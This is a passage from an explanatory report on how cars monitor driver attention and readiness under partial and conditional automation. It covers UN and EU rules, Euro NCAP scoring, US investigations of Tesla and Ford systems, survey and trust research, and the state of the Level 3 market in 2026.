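The minimum requirement covers only single long looks. The car need not warn a driver who repeatedly reads her phone for three seconds and looks up for one, even though she spends three-quarters of her time looking down. It also need not warn a driver who holds the phone up in front of the windscreen, because that position is outside the warning zone. Manufacturers may add stricter warnings for both cases.

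The official spot check is also lenient. It can use a single test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. She looks at up to 14 places in the car at two speeds, which makes up to 28 tests. A place fails only if the car misses her look three times, once in the original test and twice in repeats. If a system misses a share m of looks at random, its chance of passing is:

(1 − m³)^28

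If misses were random, a system that misses one look in five would pass the test 80% of the time, and one that misses three in ten would pass 46% of the time. Real misses are less random, since a camera that cannot detect a glance at one spot will probably miss it every time. The test is better at finding such faults. Manufacturers must also submit results from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers.

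The rule is spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that a UN forum considered a regulation based on the rule in March 2026, together with a draft on drowsiness warnings. Countries later voted 35 to 0 for the regulation, No. 183.

### Partial automation: hands and eyes

UNECE's UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, defines disengagement as the system's finding that the driver currently cannot perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. This is close to a lack of awareness and readiness. However, the car only has to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes or head point towards something relevant to driving, which does not include the dashboard.

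If the driver looks away and never responds, the reminders escalate. The table gives the latest time for each stage in the 2024 text, at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Time since she looked away | What the car does | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Tells her to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeats this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tells her to steer without assistance immediately | 433 m |
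| 18 s | Begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

The warning timetable is slower for hands off the wheel than for eyes off the road. The car must remind the driver after five seconds without her hands on the wheel, or after ten if it can confirm that she is still looking at the road. It must strengthen the reminder within another ten seconds and begin to stop within ten more, so a driver who keeps watching the road could have her hands off the wheel for 30 seconds before the car begins to stop. If the car has to begin such a stop more than once, the driver cannot use the system again until she restarts the car.

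A driver can end a reminder in much less time than it takes to regain awareness. The car may treat the driver as visually engaged again after a glance as short as 0.2 seconds, although the manufacturer must choose a duration that suits the situation and have a way to handle repeated short looks away. In the Delft clip experiment, people needed about seven seconds just to count the surrounding cars.

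If the car temporarily cannot track the driver's eyes to determine whether she is looking away, it may keep steering within its lane but must not leave it. Her hands are then the main evidence that she is still involved.

That evidence will be missing in hands-free driving, where a driver who stares ahead while daydreaming could pass the monitor's checks for as long as she stays awake. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UN working party endorsed revised rules in January 2026. These allow cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes further draft changes from March, including to the criteria for visual engagement, so the limits in the table may change.

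### Conditional automation: is the driver available?

Level 3 systems are meant to let the driver look away from the road, so UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles it or leaves the seat for more than a second.

The car must also have detected, within the past 30 seconds, at least two signs that the driver could respond, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver operates. A driver reading a book easily meets this requirement because she blinks and turns pages. If the car can't confirm two signs, it must warn the driver immediately and request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

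These limits allow a long delay. If a driver falls asleep just after giving two signs of availability, the warning might come 30 seconds later and the takeover request 15 seconds after that. The car then normally waits at least another ten seconds before it starts to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 120 km/h covers 1.8 km. The delay does little harm on an open road because the automation is still driving, but the driver could not help if unexpected roadworks appeared. The 30 seconds are a maximum, and a car that monitors eye closure could react much sooner.

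The car must strengthen an unanswered takeover request within four seconds. It must also switch off any film or game on its built-in screens when it makes the request. This helps drivers who are using those screens, but the car cannot stop a driver from reading a book.

A second check comes when she takes hold of the wheel. Before the car hands over on that basis, it must confirm that she is attentive, for which any one of three findings is enough:

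- She is looking mainly at the road ahead.
- She is looking at the rear-view mirrors.
- Her head movements are mainly directed towards driving.

This is the closest Regulation 157 comes to assessing awareness, but it still checks only gaze or head position. The driver at the roadworks could look at the cones, grip the wheel and receive control without checking the mirror that shows the van. Requiring drivers to look at both the road and the mirrors would catch that omission, but it would also delay a driver who needed to brake immediately.

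A newer draft regulation, provisionally No. 185, covers automated driving systems more broadly. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified. Vehicles that never need a human driver don't need driver monitoring, but any system that relies on a person to take over still has to establish whether that person is able to do so.

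### What earns points in Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but manufacturers want its top ratings. Before 2026, distraction and drowsiness alerts were worth two points, and driver monitoring is now worth 25, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*. The tests cover gaze, sleep, impairment and whether the driver responds, but not whether they have noticed a particular hazard.

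They close some of the gaps in the EU requirement. Looking away once for three to four seconds counts as distraction, even if the driver is looking at a side window or a passenger's face. Repeated glances away also count, typically once they add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. A driver who repeatedly reads for three seconds and looks up for one would reach that total after 13 seconds, provided the glances up were too short to reset the count. Cars can also earn points for detecting a phone held up in front of the windscreen.

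In the scoring table, the points for warnings add up to 7.5 out of 25. The other 17.5 are for responses such as earlier emergency braking, stronger lane keeping, or a safe stop when the driver is unresponsive. To earn full points for forward collisions, the car must become more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away, well before it gives a warning.

Checking a mirror for three seconds is part of driving, but the driver may miss the car ahead braking, so more sensitive collision systems are useful during the check. Euro NCAP gives points for this added sensitivity but none for warning the driver about the check. In LeBlanc and colleagues' road test, a similar adaptation produced extra collision warnings during lane changes, so the benefit depends on how well the car recognises real danger. Euro NCAP's testers also record needless warnings on public roads, and may withhold points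 if drivers would find a system seriously unacceptable.

To score any points for driver monitoring, a car that offers assisted driving must also earn at least half the marks for both monitoring and cooperation with the driver in a separate assessment of its assistance system. This condition is meant to keep drivers from relying too much on the system.

### Sleeping drivers and blocked cameras

Most evidence of misuse comes from Level 2 systems in the United States, where UN Regulation 171 does not apply. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US Transportation Secretary about Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which both require an attentive driver. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*).

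The videos cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, and some clips may be staged. Genuine clips would still be evidence that a car can keep driving unsupervised for at least a short time. A clip much longer than 18 seconds would be especially informative, because under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, a car that treated closed eyes as looking away would have to begin stopping by then.

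Krishnamoorthi also asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to fool it. Carscoops has reported on a ten-dollar doll's head that fools the monitoring. A doll can appear to face the road with its eyes open, but it doesn't blink. Checking for blinking, one of the signs of availability listed for Level 3, would make this trick harder at Level 2.

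Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in 2023 to improve its checks on drivers using Autopilot. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had classified 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The later videos give reason to doubt that the recall solved the problem, but nobody can tell from them whether misuse rose or fell without knowing how many people used the systems before and after the recall.

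NHTSA's two more recent investigations of Full Self-Driving concern the automation itself. One examines whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility, and the other covers traffic violations and crashes. Such errors make driver monitoring more important, because the driver is supposed to catch them.

### What crash investigators and insurers found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US crashes, has criticised weak driver monitoring for years. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. At the time, Autopilot judged a driver's engagement by the force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB found to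 be a poor measure.

Hands-free systems monitor the driver with a camera instead. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera monitors their eyes and head. The NTSB also investigated two fatal crashes from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night. This kind of monitoring cannot detect whether a driver facing the road has recognised a stationary car in the dark.

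The NTSB has since concluded that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to an April 2026 headline linked in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). This conclusion covers hands-free systems as a whole and doesn't separate the effect of the driver-monitoring camera from the effect of letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. A better camera might still help drivers who use these systems.

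In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published ratings of the safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems. To be rated good, a system had to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, slow the car if the driver did not respond and then stay off for the rest of the drive. It also had to work only when the driver was wearing a seat belt.

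None of the 14 systems was rated good. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal, and the other 11 were poor, including Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise. The ratings apply to the versions on sale at the time, and software updates may have changed some of them. They measure how well a system is designed to keep drivers involved, not how many crashes it prevents. None of the systems was Level 3, so the results do not show how well a car can judge whether a driver who is allowed to read is ready to take over.

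## Acceptance and use over months and years

A car can support a takeover only if someone has bought it, left the monitoring on and used the automation as its designers intended. A driver may meet some of these conditions and not others. She may refuse to pay for conditional automation (Level 3) but use it every day in a company car. She may accept a cabin camera in principle but switch off its warnings after a week. Researchers can't tell from records of heavy use whether she was reading when she should have been watching the road.

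### What drivers say they would do

*User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, by Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, reports a survey of 9,339 drivers in nine countries, conducted in February 2021, when hardly anyone had driven a Level 3 car. The online sample matched each country's population in age, gender and income. Respondents read that they could do anything in the car except sleep, but might be asked to take over at any time. They then rated statements on a five-point scale. The table combines the two points on each side of neutral.

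| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next car I buy will be conditionally automated, if available | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| I plan to use one once it becomes available | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| I intend to use one in the future | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| I would trust one | 40% | 28% | 31% |
| I would do other tasks while it drives | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| I would want to stay engaged, for example by touching the wheel | 71% | 22% | 7% |
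| I would want the car to monitor me, to make sure I can respond | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| I would not want to stop what I was doing to take over | 23% | 25% | 52% |

Although 40% of respondents did not intend to buy such a car as their next one, only 27% ruled out ever using one, so part of the reluctance is about timing. The 31% who intended to buy one can't be treated as a sales forecast, because the description gave no price.

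The 71% who said they wanted to stay engaged are harder to interpret. Someone who wants to stay involved in driving has little reason to pay for a car that lets her read. Some may have agreed because the statement gave touching the wheel as an example, which a driver can do while reading, or because agreeing sounds responsible.

Some people may have agreed with whatever they read. In the same survey, 59% said cost would be their most important consideration before buying and 56% said the benefits would be, so at least one person in seven must have agreed with both.

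The last row matters most for takeovers. Almost a quarter of respondents would not want to stop what they were doing when the car asked them to drive. Some may have meant only that they would find it annoying, and the negative wording may have confused others. Even so, a manufacturer can't assume that every buyer will stop promptly when asked.

A later survey also suggests limited enthusiasm for Level 3. S&P Global (2025) surveyed nearly 8,000 people in eight countries. About two-thirds were interested in using automated features on motorways, but respondents generally preferred driver assistance, including partial automation (Level 2), to higher levels.

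### Why trust had only a small influence

Nordhoff and colleagues used a structural equation model to estimate what lay behind people's intention to use conditional automation. An increase of one standard deviation in how useful people expected the car to be went with an increase of 0.36 in intention, with the other measures held constant. The figure was 0.30 for social influence and 0.25 for trust. (The paper's abstract ranks trust above social influence, but its coefficients give the opposite order.)

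Other work treats trust as central. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes drivers as adjusting their trust, and often their behaviour, each time they use the automation. In Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026), Zhang Xiaoyu, chief scientist at the parent group of the Chinese carmaker Changan, blames distrust for the gap between how many cars have driver assistance and how much people use it.

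Part of the disagreement comes from how the survey's model divides up the credit. The 0.25 is only the direct effect of trust. In the model, trust also makes the car seem more useful, which raises intention both directly and by making the car seem more enjoyable. Adding these paths gives:

total effect of trust = 0.245 + 0.227 × (0.360 + 0.852 × 0.058) = 0.34

The same calculation raises the effect of social influence from 0.30 to 0.79, far more than anything else. But the model's measure of social influence consisted of two statements, that the car would bring prestige and that the respondent would be proud to own one. Someone who would be proud to own a car probably already wants it, so including this measure leaves less of the variation in intention for trust to explain. The correlation between trust and intention was 0.59 when Nordhoff and colleagues held nothing else constant.

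The measure of trust was also narrow. The researchers dropped the statement "I would trust conditionally automated cars" from the model and kept two others, about being suspicious of such cars and hesitant to use them. They suggest this measure may have missed important aspects of trust.

The two lines of work also concern different decisions, buying the automation and relying on it. A person can believe that a car will drive safely in a traffic jam and still not think that worth several thousand euros. Once she owns the car, the price no longer matters, but each time she uses the automation she has to decide whether it is safe to look down at her book. Trust could therefore have a modest effect on buying and a large one on reliance. The survey cannot test this, because its respondents had never used the automation.

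### Trust across repeated drives

Studies that follow the same people can show how trust changes after purchase. In the two-month study of adaptive cruise control described earlier, trust levelled off by the fifth drive.

Trust also seems to fall between drives. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people used partial automation on five drives and rated their trust before and after each one. Average trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell a little before the next. The gains were larger than the losses, so people trusted the car significantly more before the fourth drive than before the first. On the fifth drive, the automation failed and trust fell.

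*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern over a longer period. In two simulator experiments, drivers had to take over. Their trust rose during the experiment and had dropped four months later, but it was still higher than at the start. Drivers who began with more trust, or who were more inclined to trust in general, tended to remain more trusting.

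The drop after four months may have occurred because participants forgot some of what had reassured them, rather than because they became disillusioned with the automation. They presumably did not use the simulated car in the meantime. An owner who uses the feature every day has no such gap, and her trust might stay level or keep rising. Qu and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone who uses the automation only on holiday trips. Designers of a car that estimates trust should not assume that such a driver starts a trip with the trust she had at the end of the last one.

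People who drop out can also distort long studies. Suppose 20 people rate their trust at 4 out of 7 and another 20 rate it at 6, for an average of 5. If ten of the less trusting people do not return four months later, the average rises to 5.3 although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only people who took part both times, but they then learn little about the drivers who disliked the automation enough to leave.

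Neither study establishes that trust became more accurate with time. The drop in trust after the failure on the fifth drive was at least in the right direction. Qu and colleagues also found that drivers trusted the car more when it asked them to monitor the road before asking them to take over. The warning gives drivers more time to prepare, so some extra trust may be warranted, but the increase would count as calibration only if the car were safer by a similar amount.

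### Learning the timing of reminders

Drivers learn how the monitor behaves as well as how the car drives. A driver who gets a reminder whenever she looks away for five seconds may start to watch the road more. She may also learn to look up after four and a half seconds, which a monitor that counts only single long glances would not catch. The UN rules for partial automation and Euro NCAP's tests also cover repeated glances.

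A falling number of reminders is therefore weak evidence that drivers are paying more attention. The Volvo employees in the earlier field test triggered slightly fewer warnings while their glances away from the road grew longer. They may have learned to look up just before the limit or become more relaxed in a familiar car, or the pattern may be due to chance.

The lengths of individual glances would help distinguish these explanations. If drivers learn the timing, their glances should bunch just below the limit, and the bunch should move when researchers change the limit. If drivers become more attentive, they should spend less time looking away overall, including in glances too short to trigger a reminder.

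A monitor could shorten its limit on glances away from the road when traffic is dense or the car ahead is slowing. This would be harder to exploit than a fixed limit and would match the danger better. But drivers may not understand why a glance that was acceptable yesterday sets off a warning today, and may conclude that the monitor is faulty.

### Living with a cabin camera

Most people in Nordhoff and colleagues' survey said they would want the car to monitor them, but they were judging only an idea. The survey statement gave a safety reason for monitoring and did not mention false alarms or where the camera's data would go. The researchers left this statement out of their model, so the survey does not show whether people who accept monitoring are more likely to want the car.

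Distraction warnings have been compulsory in new cars in the EU since July 2026. Carscoops reported that month that car reviewers were complaining about systems that mistook ordinary blinking and head movements for drowsiness and told drivers to take a break. Some people also expected the equipment to make cars more expensive.

These complaints are early and come from reviewers, who move between unfamiliar cars and may notice warnings that an owner would get used to. They are consistent with the earlier evidence that even a fairly accurate system gives an attentive driver many needless warnings, but they don't show how often the systems are wrong or how many owners object.

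A driver who finds the distraction warning irritating can turn it off for the rest of the drive. Manufacturers therefore have to consider how many drivers will put up with a system as well as how many lapses it detects:

share of lapses caught = share detected when on × share of driving with the system on

A strict monitor can catch fewer lapses than a more tolerant one if drivers turn it off more often. In a hypothetical example, a strict monitor detects 90% of lapses while it is on, but is on for only 70% of driving, so it catches 63% of all lapses. A more tolerant monitor that detects 75% and is on for 95% of driving catches 71%, although it would do worse in a laboratory test where both stay on. If the drivers who turn off the strict monitor are also the ones who look away most, it would catch less than 63%.

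Privacy is a separate objection that more accurate software would not remove. According to Carscoops, the EU rules require a closed-loop system, which should keep the driver's data inside the car, but privacy advocates say regulators have not set up independent audits to check this. Carscoops also cites a report by the Belgian broadcaster VRT that Volvo acknowledged processing driver-monitoring data on external servers. If the report is accurate, drivers can't tell from the camera whether their data leaves the car.

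Keeping the data in the car would also limit some of the systems researchers have proposed. A car could still learn its own driver's habits, but to learn from rare failed takeovers, a manufacturer would need records from many thousands of cars. It could ask owners for permission to collect a short summary of each takeover, with the response time and hardest braking, for example, but no video. That would be less intrusive, but it would lose the gaze data needed to work out what a driver had missed. In a company car or a rental, the owner who gives permission may not be the person the camera films.

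### Conditional automation on the market in late 2026

Carmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly withdrawn the conditionally automated (Level 3) cars they once sold. In February 2026, Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that German buyers could get Level 3 only in the BMW 7 Series and in Mercedes' S-Class and EQS. Each system worked in traffic jams or slow traffic, up to either 60 or 95 km/h. BMW had charged €6,000 for its version since March 2024.

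Both companies have since left it out of their updated models. BMW's head of development said too few customers had chosen the system to make it profitable, BMWBLOG reported. BMW is still developing the technology, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system on sale in the United States, according to InsideEVs. It worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to WardsAuto. The updated S-Class does not offer it.

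Mercedes' longer-term plans are less clear. The company told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In November 2026, however, a Chinese news site reported that Mercedes' technology chief now planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030 (reposted by 凤凰网 as *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes both Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 only for now.

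S&P Global (2026) attributes the withdrawals to high costs, narrow operating conditions, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. It also says the systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. Each time a system switches off, a driver who is reading has to take over again.

A rough calculation shows why few people paid. An owner who spends half an hour a week in suitable traffic jams and keeps the car for five years would use the system for 130 hours. At €6,000, that is about €46 per hour of use. This fits the survey's finding that usefulness had a stronger direct effect than trust on people's intention to use such a car. Poor sales of an expensive traffic-jam feature in luxury cars are weak evidence that people distrust Level 3, or that they would reject a cheaper system that worked at motorway speed.

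General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, then extend it to its large SUVs and pickups, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. In Japan, Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in 2021.

China is moving towards Level 3 as the German brands step back, but so far on a small scale. *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025) reported that the government approved one model each from Changan and BAIC in December 2025. The cars may use Level 3 only in congested traffic on certain fast roads in Beijing and Chongqing, and may not change lanes. Changan's pilot began with 46 cars (Caixin, *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads*, 2025). A second round of approvals was under way by October 2026, according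 to a ministry official cited in 中华网's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中 从“个案破冰”到“体系验证* (2026).

Other companies are still testing. Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BYD can now test at up to 120 km/h, and a senior executive has said that sales could begin in 2028 (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*). The unexpected roadworks in the earlier examples are a realistic test of takeover support at that speed, but they rarely were for a system confined to traffic jams.

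### How much drivers use partial automation

Partial automation is far more common. According to Chinese government figures reported by Gasgoo, 70.5% of new passenger cars had it in 2026, up from 16.2% in 2020. A version that follows a navigation route was in 34.2% of new cars.

Those figures count cars that have the feature, whether or not anyone uses it. Huawei, which supplies driver assistance to several Chinese brands, reports that 97.5% of its users were active in the first half of 2026, 94.6% in September and 90.2% during the October national holiday. The share falls as the period gets shorter, as it would if a single use were enough to count someone as active. Cars with one recent version of the system covered 60.8% of their total distance with assistance on, which is a more informative figure. Gasgoo points out that Huawei's customers do not represent all drivers.

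Some Chinese drivers say online that they hesitate to use assistance at night, in rain or fog, or on roads shared with bicycles and scooters. If the system performs worse in those conditions, a driver who uses it on a clear motorway and switches it off in fog has well-calibrated trust, although Zhang would count the hesitation as a trust problem. In that case, getting her to use it more in fog would improve the usage figures but make her driving more dangerous.

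Ford's figures for BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, also show heavy use. Drivers have covered a billion miles (1.6 billion km) with it in five years, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford put more than half a million equipped vehicles on the road in 2025, 80% more than the year before, and use of the system rose 88%. Much of that growth may come from more cars having BlueCruise, so it does not show that each driver relies on the system more.

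Dividing the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that US investigators examined by the billion miles driven with the system would not give a valid crash rate, because investigators do not examine every crash. Even a complete crash rate could not be compared directly with that of ordinary driving, because BlueCruise works only on approved roads and its drivers can take over when conditions get difficult. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on the same kinds of road in the same weather, with and without the system, and would have to include crashes that happened just after a driver took over.

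### When an update changes the car

Manufacturers change a car's software after the sale, so what a driver has learned about the car's limits can suddenly become outdated. The first version of BlueCruise kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A 2022 update added hands-free lane changes without new hardware. Version 1.4, from 2024, stays engaged eight times as long as the first version, according to Dnistran.

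That makes the system more pleasant to use, but it gives drivers less practice at taking over. In the earlier comparison of experiments, people took over a second faster the second time than the first. If the original version handed back control every ten minutes, a driver who used it for 40 hours a year would have had 240 handovers. With the newer version she would have 30, and these may surprise her more.

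Old experience can also mislead a driver about how well the car will cope. The table shows an example with roadworks, using the learning rule described earlier, which estimates the chance of success from past successes and failures. The figures are invented, for two drivers who have each been through 20 sets of roadworks before an update.

| | Update improves the car | Update makes the car worse |
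|---|---|---|
| Experience before the update | 10 successes, 10 failures | 20 successes, no failures |
| Driver's estimate before the update | 50% | 95% |
| Real success rate after the update | 95% | 50% |
| Experience after the update | 10 successes | 2 successes, 2 failures |
| Driver's estimate if she counts everything | 66% | 88% |
| Driver's estimate if she counts only the new version | 92% | 50% |

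The first driver now trusts the car too little and will take over needlessly. The second is in more danger, because two failures in four attempts have barely reduced her confidence. Both would do better to disregard what they saw at roadworks before the update. Their experience on open motorway is still useful if the car's behaviour there has not changed.

A useful update message would list the situations in which the car now behaves differently and state whether the driver has to do anything new. A message that mentions only "various improvements" does not help drivers decide which of their past experience with the car to disregard. After a large update, drivers may also have to experience a wide range of situations again before they know the car's limits, which will take longer if they read while the car drives itself at Level 3.

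An update can also affect the software that estimates the driver's state. A predictor trained on takeover requests from one version may be wrong about requests from the next, since takeover times depend on how much warning the car gives. Developers would need to retest the predictor whenever they changed the timing of requests or the situations that trigger them. If they change the timing of attention reminders, drivers who have learned the old timing will have to learn the new one.

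Replacing the car can cause a similar problem. The owner of an older Mercedes S-Class with Drive Pilot could read in a traffic jam that met the system's conditions. The new S-Class can change lanes by itself and handle complex city traffic, but it is partially automated, so she must always watch the road. If she judges the new car by how well it drives, she may conclude that reading is safer than before. According to WardsAuto, the new system mainly needs backup steering, braking and power to reach Level 3. She cannot tell whether a car has these backups by watching it drive.
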